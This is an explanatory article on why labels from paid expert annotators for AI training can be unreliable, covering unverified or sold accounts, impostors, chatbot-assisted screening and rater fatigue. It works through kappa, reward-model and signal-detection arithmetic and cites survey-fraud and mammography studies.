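# Quality failures among paid expert annotators: unverified credentials, fatigue and labels written by language models

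## How paid experts supply the judgments that train AI systems

Expert annotators are specialists whom AI developers pay to produce or judge data for training and testing AI systems. They include doctors, lawyers, physicists, bankers and programmers. Suppliers recruit most of them as independent contractors, collect their judgments and sell these to developers. Each judgment is called a label, and it can be a choice between two answers, a score, a written correction or a list of grading criteria. Developers use labels mainly to improve large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

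A label is worth its price only if the annotator has the expertise, concentrates and makes the judgment themselves. But annotators may lack the qualifications they claim, be too tired after hours of rating to notice a mistake, or paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer.

An invented example shows how much one label can matter. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot about starting the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a bladder infection. A supplier pays a physician to choose the better of two answers. Answer A warns that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding, and tells the patient to ask the prescriber about another antibiotic or extra blood tests. Answer B is longer and warmer, and advises taking the two drugs several hours apart. That advice is wrong, even though it sounds careful.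 The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so spacing the doses does not help.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Developers at first relied largely on generalists. Much of ChatGPT's fluency came from thousands of people whom the suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write sample replies and grade the model's own. In *You Could Be Next*, an investigation that The Verge published with New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) reports that the industry began to worry around the start of 2025 that this approach had plateaued. It produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model improve by trial and error.

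Medicine, law and finance have few automatic tests of that kind, so developers began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. The warfarin question shows why generalists are not enough. A careful reader without medical training could easily prefer Answer B, and a model trained on many such choices would learn to sound reassuring. *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, a market analysis by the research firm Sacra, links the move to specialists with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering.

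General annotation work still exists. Dzieza describes a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. The supplier later restarted it at $16. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

### What the specialists deliver

The simplest judgment an annotator produces is a preference label, which identifies the best of two or more answers. In the example it is the letter A, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. A score rates one answer on a scale. Annotators also write the ideal answer, which the industry calls a "golden output". Sometimes they add a reasoning trace, an account of every step that leads to that answer.

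Much of the current work is writing rubrics, which are checklists that define a good response. A rubric for the warfarin question might give 5 points for naming the bleeding risk and 4 for suggesting another antibiotic or extra blood tests, and subtract 6 for claiming that spacing the doses makes the combination safe. Answer A would score 9 and Answer B −6. Other people or a model can then apply the rubric to thousands of new answers, so a mistake in a rubric has wider effects than a mistake in one choice. Developers often want rubrics only for questions that their models still get wrong. Annotators therefore have to invent "stumpers", requests that make the model fail, and this gets harder as models improve. A linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 one a week was a good pace.

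Corrections take more work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous engineer circe describes a friend who produced mathematical data for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend posed a question with a single final answer, and a model tried to solve it. If the model's reasoning failed, he marked the first wrong line and rewrote it, and the model tried again from there. Reaching a sound argument typically took up to three or four corrections. If the model solved the problem quickly, Outlier judged the question too easy and paid nothing.

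### The size of the market

Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, is among the largest suppliers. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). AI model companies supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and about two-thirds of revenue went to contractors. These two figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

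| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion | annualized, June 2026 | Riley |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | annualized | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | circe |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion | annualized, April 2026 | Sacra |
| micro1 | $300 million | annualized, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Sacra |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |

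The figures come from different dates and most are estimates, so the table is a better guide to the scale of the business than to rankings within it.

Around 30,000 experts work on Mercor's platform in a given week, according to Dzieza. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid", but that figure probably includes everyone who has signed up.

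PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 to software engineers. A dermatologist can make $250, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). Few people can fill a working week at such rates. Outlier advertised $50 an hour to circe's friend, but half of the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. If both kinds of task take equally long, the average is $37.50 an hour, and the unpaid hours spent on questions that turned out too easy lower it further.

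### One label from recruitment to use

The physician in the example might find the job through a LinkedIn advertisement or an acquaintance, since Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Mercor screens every candidate with a 20-minute video interview, in which an AI voice agent reviews the résumé and asks follow-up questions, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company analyses for investors. Prolific, in a listing for lawyers, asks for "verifiable" professional experience and a test of 10 to 15 minutes. Unverified or inflated credentials enter the process at this stage, because a short interview can show whether someone talks fluently about blood thinners but not whether they hold a medical license.

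Katya, the pseudonymous writer whose story opens Dzieza's investigation, passed such an interview. Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal responses and rubrics, and each task took several hours.

At the production stage, the physician reads the instructions, compares the two answers and submits a choice while software records the time. Fatigue becomes a problem at this stage. Dzieza's interviewees describe 16-hour days, work that arrives without notice in the evening, and time limits that shrink as a project goes on. One retail specialist's target for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. LLM-written labels, which a model wholly or largely produces but the annotator submits as personal judgment, also enter at this stage. Suppliers strictly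 forbid them, but the retail specialist admitted to getting help from chatbots once the target had dropped.

Dzieza spoke with more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. Their accounts show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something closer to a full-time job.

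A reviewer, often another contractor, then checks the label. On Outlier, other mathematicians had to approve every question and its answer. Review can catch mistakes, but the reviewer may also be unqualified, tired or relying on a chatbot. Outlier paid half as much per hour for reviewing as for writing questions.

The supplier delivers approved labels to the developer in batches. The developer often then halts the project to see how the new data affect its model, and may later ask for something slightly different. This test measures the batch as a whole, so a batch of 10,000 medical labels can raise a model's average score even if several hundred are wrong.

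Many preference labels go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. It assigns each answer a number, and in the usual design the difference between two numbers gives the predicted choice:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives Answer A a score of 1 and the warmer Answer B a score of 2, which means it predicts a 27% chance that the physician will choose A. When the physician chooses A, training raises the scores of A and answers with similar features relative to B's. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. One label therefore affects replies to questions that no physician has read, and a mistaken choice of B pushes those replies in the wrong direction.

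Other labels become part of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The physician's judgment then serves as the answer key, and if it is wrong, models that answer correctly lose marks. Some fields have little else to check models against. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* indexes 29 benchmarks and finds that they cover 208 of 923 US occupations, including only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells such tests and has an interest in showing gaps, but the count suggests that many professions have no public test that could expose bad training data.

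### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer, which is exactly what the developer is paying to find out. Suppliers and researchers therefore often measure agreement instead, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Some agreement comes about by luck, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

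kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 pairs of answers about drug interactions. A kappa of 1 would mean they agreed on every pair, and 0 would mean they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

| | Second physician picks A | Second physician picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician picks A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
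| First physician picks B | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 85 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.85. Given how often each picks each letter, the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 (0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which many researchers would accept as good.

Now suppose that both physicians believe that spacing doses prevents drug interactions in general. The belief is understandable because spacing does prevent some interactions. Calcium tablets, for example, block the absorption of thyroid hormone only if the patient takes the two close together. On 20 of the 85 pairs where the physicians agree, this belief leads both to the same wrong answer. On the 15 pairs where they differ, say the first physician is right on 8 and the second on the other 7. Their accuracy is then 73% and 72%. Kappa is still 0.70, and it would be 0.70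 even if they were both wrong on all 85, because the formula doesn't use the correct answers.

### Random and shared errors

The 20 pairs in the example contain shared errors, which are mistakes that several annotators make on the same items for a common reason. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, have no common cause and fall on different items for different people. Extra annotators help a great deal against random errors. If three physicians each err at random on 10% of pairs, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. If all three err on the same 10% because they share a false belief, the majority will be wrong on 10%, and adding a hundred physicians with that belief would not lower that rate.

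Random errors and shared errors affect the reward model differently. Suppose 90% of competent physicians would choose Answer A, and a fifth of all labels flip at random. A still wins 74% of the recorded choices (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the training signal is weaker but still favors A. If annotators share an error about spacing doses, the majority can shift to B, and more data of the same kind will only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

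### Why hard tasks hide the failures

An engineer who buys labels for street photographs can open fifty of them and check whether the annotators marked the bicycles. On the warfarin question, the same engineer sees two polished paragraphs and a letter, and can't tell whether the letter is right. Checking it takes another physician, whom the engineer also needs a reason to trust. Gold questions, which are items with a known correct label that a supplier mixes into the work to measure accuracy, have the same problem because a competent expert has to write them.

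Disagreement between experts is also harder to interpret. If two people disagree about whether something is a bicycle, one of them was probably careless, but two physicians may disagree about a treatment because the evidence is unsettled, and a preference about tone may have no correct answer. Secrecy removes another check. Suppliers refer to the customer only as "the client", confidentiality agreements stop annotators from describing their work, and circe reports that Outlier forbids them to talk to one another on its platform. A physician who spots a mistake in a rubric may therefore have no colleague to raise it with. The data may not show whether a label came from an impostor, an exhausted specialist or a chatbot, because each can choose B and write a fluent sentence about taking the pills a few hours apart.

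## Claimed expertise that nobody has verified

Suppose that the supplier in the warfarin example has recorded its annotator as a physician. That record can mislead a developer in four ways:

- The annotator invented the medical degree.
- A real physician opened the account, then lent or sold it to somebody else.
- The annotator is a physician in the wrong specialty, such as a dermatologist who last prescribed warfarin in training.
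- The annotator is the right kind of physician but is poor at this task. A medical license shows that someone may treat patients, which is different from spotting one false sentence in a confident paragraph.

All four are forms of credential inflation, because the annotator or the supplier claims more expertise than the annotator brings to the label. Only inventing a degree and passing an account to someone else require dishonesty. The table shows what each common check can catch in principle.

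| Check | Invented credential | Borrowed or sold account | Wrong specialty | Right credential, poor labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | No | No | Only if the form asks | No |
| Résumé | Only if details conflict | No | Often | No |
| Automated interview | Only if the applicant lacks fluency | Only if the actual worker attends | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Qualification test | Yes, unless the applicant gets help | Only if the actual worker takes it | Yes, if the questions are specialized | Yes, if it resembles the work |
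| Identity check | No | Only if repeated during the work | No | No |
| License register | Yes, with an identity check | No | Sometimes | No |

A license register is an official list of the people who may practice a profession. Searching it exposes an invented license, but an impostor can give a real doctor's name, so annotators' identities also need checking. US states license physicians to practice medicine in general, so a register entry may not show that an annotator has claimed the wrong specialty. Physicists and most programmers have no such register.

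### Invented credentials and the Bulba Experts program

Applicants can invent work experience to match a job advertisement. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that the newsroom received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Several listed past work that closely matched the advertisement but made no sense for the stated employer. One applicant claimed to have built data dashboards with journalists while working at a trucking company. Another claimed to have built Blacklight, one of The Markup's own tools. The newsroom could tell that this was false because it knew who had built Blacklight, but a supplier that recruits cardiologists has no such inside knowledge of their careers.

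Former contractors say Scale AI skipped even basic checks on Bulba Experts, a program that trained Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts in the relevant fields. Sam Blum of Inc. magazine obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, and Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarizes the finding as a flood of "spammy behavior" from unqualified contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that a former contributor told Inc. many people lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, said clients required certain degrees but "there were no verification checks."

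The documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning that ChatGPT had generated. Many still got paid. The queue manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once sent 800 spammers to a single group. Some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

In memos, Scale told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes qualified people from those countries without screening out unqualified people from elsewhere. Scale also seems to have banned some individuals by mistake. Business Insider separately found company spreadsheets that sorted contractors into groups such as "high quality" and "cheating" and marked some as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

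A Scale spokesperson replied that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" to remove spam before delivery. Those safeguards may catch gibberish, but a spam filter is less likely to stop a fluent paragraph about spacing out warfarin doses. The spokesperson didn't say in that reply whether anyone verified degrees. The case is good evidence that a major supplier could run an expert program without checking expertise, but weaker evidence of how widespread the problem was, since Landymore gives no figure for how many contributors lacked the required degree.

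### Borrowed and sold accounts

An identity check at sign-up confirms that a real person opened the account, but not who does the work a month later. Reporters for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts for Scale AI's Outlier platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* explains that Outlier pays more to people in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through a Spanish or Canadian account.

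One reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", offered to open an Outlier account in that name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home, and entered Bartolome's phone number. Outlier texted that number and asked for photo identification. The reporters stopped there, but Bartolome could have uploaded a genuine document. Felix said he got ten such accounts ready for work every day.

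In a second experiment, a reporter using a Romanian alias advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. "Victor" claimed skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and said the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50%. "Mugo" offered a team to work on mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

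Account sellers' boasts are poor evidence of the trade's size. One seller took $100 from Bartolome, demanded $50 more and never handed over an account. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider flagged them. These figures show that the market is easy to find, but not what share of labels comes from bought accounts.

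Some of the hidden workers may be good at the job. One man in Nairobi described mathematical problem-solving as his expertise, and his labels could be better than the account owner's. The supplier still cannot judge him, because it links his accuracy to another person's degree. If it bans the account, he can start again under a new name with a clean record.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it monitors behavior and investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the tasks.

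### How often people claim to qualify when they do not

Suppliers don't publish the share of applicants who lie about their expertise. Researchers have measured similar lying in paid surveys, because many surveys admit only people with a certain characteristic.

In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) studied people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked roughly 1,000 people many questions about themselves when those people had nothing to gain from a false answer. Later they invited the same people to paid surveys with an entry requirement and counted how many changed their answer to get in.

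| Entry requirement | Met it according to the first survey | Impostors among paid respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% |
| Female | 49% | 25% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% |
| Aged 50 or older | 13% | 43% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% |

Answers can also change because someone has bought a kayak or made a mistake on the form, so the researchers asked four of these questions in surveys that admitted everyone. Only 0% to 4% of respondents changed their answer in those surveys. Nearly all the rest of the inconsistency therefore came from respondents wanting to qualify.

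When asked which brands of dog food they bought, 90% of the impostors also chose a national brand, compared with 82% of real pet owners. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest that impostors avoid answers such as "none" because they want to seem knowledgeable. If false physicians do the same, they will rarely admit that they cannot judge an answer, and they will tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

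Impostors' large share of the sample in the table comes more from the rarity of kayak owners than from widespread dishonesty. About 930 of the 1,000 people had said that they owned no kayak, and about 120 of them (13%) entered the survey as owners. They still outnumbered the real owners by almost five to one. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found the same pattern across four studies on Mechanical Turk. Most people answered screening questions honestly, but impostors could make up a large share of the final sample when the target group was rare.

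Paying less may not reduce false claims of expertise. Penn Medicine describes an experiment that offered people $5, $10 or $20 for a survey and asked whether they had recently had a flu vaccination. Between 62% and 63% reported one when the survey required it, compared with 42% to 47% when the survey required people who hadn't had one. The researchers estimated that 10.5% to 22.8% of participants lied, and higher payments did not raise the rate. But $20 is far below a specialist's hourly rate for annotation, so the experiment doesn't show whether such rates attract more impostors.

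Studies of programmers are relevant to expert annotation because they test a professional skill. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Do you really code?*, gave 16 short questions to 52 people who listed programming as a skill on Clickworker, a marketplace for online tasks. They gave the same questions to 50 computer science students and professional developers whose ability they had confirmed. Of the Clickworker group, 42% scored below the weakest person in the confirmed group, and seven of the 52 later ticked "I don't program." In an earlier survey, 129 people claimed programming skills, but only 33 could work out what a few lines of simple code would print.

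Some of these people probably believed what they claimed. Danilova and colleagues point out that someone who uses Excel or writes web pages may consider that programming.

For *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024) recruited software professionals through Prolific, which checked identities but not self-reported skills. They judged 436 of 914 respondents to be genuine and suitable in one study, and 480 of 1,000 in the next. The rejected respondents were not all impostors, because the first screening step removed everyone who said they did not work in the kind of team under study, including honest people. Later steps removed people who pasted the question back as an answer or wrote that they knew nothing about the subject.

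### How rare expertise changes the odds

The same arithmetic applies to a supplier that recruits specialists. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement for experts in drug interactions, and 1% of them qualify. All 100 real experts apply, and 3% of the other 9,900 people falsely claim to qualify. That makes 297 impostors among 397 claimants, so only about 25% are real experts.

Now suppose the job needs a more common skill, one that 20% of the 10,000 have. Then 2,000 real experts and 240 impostors claim it, so 89% of the claimants are real. People lie at the same rate in both cases. A supplier that has recruited programmers for years with few problems could therefore use the same form to recruit specialists in a rare disease and get mostly impostors.

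The example is simpler than a real labor market. Recruiters who approach specialists by name start with a much better pool than those who advertise openly, and referrals may also help. But real experts with full-time jobs may be less likely to apply than people with nothing else to do. If only half of the 100 specialists apply, the share of applicants who are real specialists falls from 25% to 14%.

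### Tests and interviews that a chatbot can pass

A qualification test should raise the share of real experts. Suppose that 90% of real experts pass it and only 10% of impostors do. Of the 397 claimants, 90 experts and about 30 impostors remain, so the share of experts rises from 25% to 75%. But if help from an LLM lets 80% of impostors pass, about 238 of them remain, and the share of experts is only 27%.

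| Share of the 10,000 who qualify | Real claimants before the test | After the test, if 10% of impostors pass | After the test, if 80% of impostors pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 75% | 27% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 90% |

The value of the test depends on the ratio between the two pass rates:

real experts per impostor after the test = real experts per impostor before the test × (pass rate of experts / pass rate of impostors)

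If 90% of real experts and 10% of impostors pass a screening test, a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is a real expert by 9. If 80% of impostors pass, it multiplies those odds by only 1.125, which is hardly worth the applicants' time. A second test of the same kind adds little, because an impostor who used a chatbot for the first can use it again.

The 10% and 80% are invented, but experiments suggest outside help can change pass rates by this much. Danilova and colleagues recruited 47 people who did not list programming as a skill and asked them to pose as programmers. The researchers paid them 2 euros for taking part and 2 more for each correct answer, and let them use any method, including the internet. The table compares them with the confirmed programmers and with 100 people from an earlier round, most of whom reported no programming experience and had no reward for passing.

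| Question | Confirmed programmers | Non-programmers, no reward | Non-programmers paid to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a compiler does | 100% | 33% | 77% |
| What a recursive function is | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| Which value suits a Boolean | 100% | 25% | 77% |
| What a function's parameter is | 100% | 13% | 28% |
| What a short program prints | 94% | 7% | 26% |

The paid group could not choose "I don't know", so some of the improvement came from guessing. With five or six options per question, a blind guess is right 17% to 20% of the time. Guessing accounts for most of the rise on the last two questions, which required people to read a piece of code that no search engine had indexed, but not on the first three, which they could look up.

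Time limits can also screen out non-programmers, because looking up an answer takes time. On a question about a recursive function, a 30-second limit would have stopped 28 of the 36 non-programmers who answered correctly, while rejecting 4 of the 50 real programmers.

These defenses date from before ChatGPT. A chatbot can explain unfamiliar code in seconds, which defeats both the code-reading questions and the time limit. Alami and colleagues gave up on this type of question for that reason, though they did not measure how many non-programmers would now pass. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (2024) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI did very well at obtaining online certificates for programming skills. A certificate may therefore show only that the applicant had access to a chatbot.

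Researchers have tried several ways to stop participants from using chatbots to pass entry tests. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed its code as images because ChatGPT limits how many image questions a free user can ask, but anyone who pays for a subscription can avoid that obstacle. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) dropped the entry test and hid three control questions with clear answers among the real ones. Its screening removed 4 of 64 participants. Hidden questions make cheating more tedious because participants must use a chatbot for the whole job, not just the entry test.

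In a third study, Alami and colleagues asked applicants to write a short function and describe a project they had worked on, and warned them that they would check for AI-written text. About 30% dropped out, and 197 of the 200 who finished qualified. The warning may have scared off impostors. It may also have made little difference to those who stayed, because a chatbot can easily write such a function and the team's detector was ChatGPT. The researchers had no independent proof of who was a software engineer, so the high pass rate doesn't show that the screening worked.

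Asking for evidence can have a larger effect. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* reports that one of its authors advertised a survey for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people began it, and all but 33 left when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some may have been honest people who disliked the extra work, but this is unlikely to explain most of the departures.

Live conversation used to be a stronger check than a form. Expert networks, which connect investors with specialists for paid consultations, depend on it. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that high demand for people who understand AI has also brought impostors to these networks. The networks are adding identity verification, more screening and questions designed to expose AI avatars, computer-generated faces that speak for the applicant. In health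 research, Harden (2026) describes impostors who disrupted online focus groups, after which the researchers added identity checks.

Mercor's automated interview is also vulnerable to impostors. A candidate can read out a chatbot's good answer about warfarin, and the AI interviewer has no contact at the candidate's hospital who could confirm their background.

### Whether real credentials predict accurate labels

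A supplier that verifies every degree must still decide which degree a task needs, because an accurate description such as "software engineer" can be too broad. *Reading Between the Code Lines* needed programmers who also understood software security, so it tested programming skill and security knowledge separately. It found only 81 of 200 self-declared programmers suitable. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) screened software engineers with a programming task and other questions, and planned for three participants to review each person's code. Some submissions got fewer than three reviews because too few of the other participants knew the programming language used.

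In medical labeling, a supplier that searches its database for "physician" may send a question about warfarin to a radiologist. The radiologist's license is valid, and a general medical test may not reveal a gap in their knowledge of warfarin, but a few questions about blood thinners would.

Years of experience are also an uncertain measure of skill. Danilova and colleagues cite a study by Bergersen and others in which 65 professional developers solved 19 programming tasks over two days. Experience correlated with skill, most strongly in the first year, but the correlation disappeared after about four years. On that evidence, requiring ten years' experience would exclude many people without making the remaining group more skilled.

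The largest direct test comes from school examinations. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied 1,329 people who scored short written answers by American pupils in grades 3 to 11. The work closely resembles rubric-based annotation. Raters learned a rubric, studied examples and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. About 5% of the answers were gold questions, which gave Palermo 644,670 scores to check. These scores were off by about 0.15 points on average, equivalent to roughly one score in seven being off by a point.

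Raters with graduate degrees were no more accurate than those with only a bachelor's degree. The estimated difference was 0.004 points in favor of raters with only a bachelor's degree, and its margin of error included zero. Having a doctorate or other terminal degree, experience on earlier scoring projects or a current teaching license made no clear difference either.

Results on the qualification test predicted accuracy only slightly. Raters who had scored at least one test answer two points away from the correct score were off by an extra 0.02 points on average in the real work. A rater who matched the experts on 90% of the test answers did better than one who matched on 70%, but by less than 0.02 points.

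One reason may be that the test was so short. Raters had to get 7 of 10 answers right on either of two sets. Someone who gets only 60% of answers right on average would reach 7 on at least one set by luck 62% of the time, ignoring the extra rule that a two-point miss fails the set. A longer test would separate strong raters from weak ones more reliably.

Everyone in the study had a four-year degree and had passed an interview and the test, so Palermo could compare more education with less, but not qualified people with impostors. Training and monitoring may also have evened out initial differences. The study therefore does not show that credentials are useless. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company, and argues that some states' requirements for experienced raters or teachers add cost without a clear benefit. That conclusion suits the company's interests, although the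 sample is large and the analysis detailed.

The subject being graded also matters. Most educated adults can learn to judge whether a twelve-year-old's paragraph uses evidence. Palermo cites an earlier experiment on a biology examination in which the link between education and accuracy did depend on how much thought the answers took to evaluate. That experiment included people who had failed the qualifying test, so it covered a wider range of ability.

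For the warfarin question, the value of a medical degree probably depends on whether the annotator is asked to write the rubric or apply it. If the rubric subtracts 6 points for the claim that spacing the doses makes the drugs safe, a careful reader without medical training can apply it. Writing that line takes someone who knows the claim is false. A supplier that checks credentials equally for both jobs will spend too much on people who apply rubrics and may spend too little on those who write them.

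## What long rating sessions do to accuracy

Suppose the annotator in the warfarin example really is a physician, knows blood thinners well and has been comparing answers for nine hours. An experiment with language-test raters suggests that labels from the ninth hour will be worse than those from the first. But in the largest studies of experts at work, which cover breast screening, readers raised fewer alarms as a session went on and lost little or none of their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. There is little evidence on people who compare long model answers.

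### Losing ability and shifting the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard framework for analyzing rating errors, distinguishes discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, from the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a rater needs before giving a positive verdict. A tired rater may lose discrimination, or may keep it but need more evidence before giving a positive verdict.

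Suppose the physician checks 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 contain dangerous advice, and flags the ones that seem dangerous.

| Physician's state | Dangerous answers flagged, of 100 | Safe answers flagged, of 900 | Correct verdicts, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 144 | 840 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 69 | 60 | 909 |
| Later, with less discrimination | 69 | 278 | 691 |

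In both later states the physician catches 69 dangerous answers instead of 84, so a supplier that counts only the catches can't tell what has changed. The false alarms show the difference. Researchers combine the two rates into a measure of discrimination, called d′, and a measure of the threshold, called c:

d′ = z(share of dangerous answers flagged) − z(share of safe answers flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of dangerous answers flagged) + z(share of safe answers flagged)]

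Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. At the start, d′ is 2 and c is 0. The higher threshold changes only c, which rises to 0.5, and the loss of discrimination changes only d′, which falls to 1.

Whether a higher threshold does harm depends on how common the errors are. In the table, the higher threshold raises the share of correct verdicts from 84% to 91%, because most answers are safe and the physician wrongly flags fewer of them. If half of the answers were dangerous, the same shift would lower that share from 84% to 81%. Developers often want labels for questions their models get wrong, so annotators may see far more errors than a doctor screening healthy people.

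Unlike someone watching for a signal, an annotator who must choose between Answer A and Answer B cannot withhold an alarm, so fatigue would have to appear as lower accuracy or a growing habit, such as picking the left or the longer answer. Picking the left answer only adds random errors if the software shuffles the positions. Picking the longer answer is more harmful because many tired annotators may share the habit and the reward model can learn it.

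### From radar operators to breast screening

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a decline over time in how well people detect rare targets. Britain's Royal Air Force noticed it during the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then asked observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

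Many laboratory experiments have found the same decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but knew of only four in real workplaces. Two of the four were of radar operators, and only one of those found a decline. The third found that airport baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. The fourth was the Norwegian study described below.

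Watching a clock for jumps of its hand is a poor model of annotation because each jump is over in a moment and the experimenter sets the pace, whereas an annotator can reread a paragraph. Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) is a closer match because the expert decides how long to look and when to stop.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed 360 specialists' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening program. Software recorded the time of each decision, and the researchers treated any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. They also knew which women developed symptoms and were diagnosed with cancer within three years, so they could count cancers that both of a woman's readers had missed.

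Researchers found no statistically significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases without a break, which took most readers more than two hours. The recall rate, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Most women whom readers recall do not have cancer, so the lower rate meant fewer unnecessary tests. The average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

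The researchers checked two other explanations for the fall in the recall rate. The first was that women with more suspicious mammograms came first in each list. In half of the trial that supplied the data, however, the second specialist read the list in reverse order, and the recall rate still fell for both specialists. The second was that faster specialists with low recall rates chose longer sessions, but the rate fell in the same way when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length.

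In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021), Backmann, Larsen and colleagues studied 2,937,312 readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. They used a statistical model to estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy women a reader clears. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas above to their estimates.

| | 10th reading | 60th | 150th | 300th |
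|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.78 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

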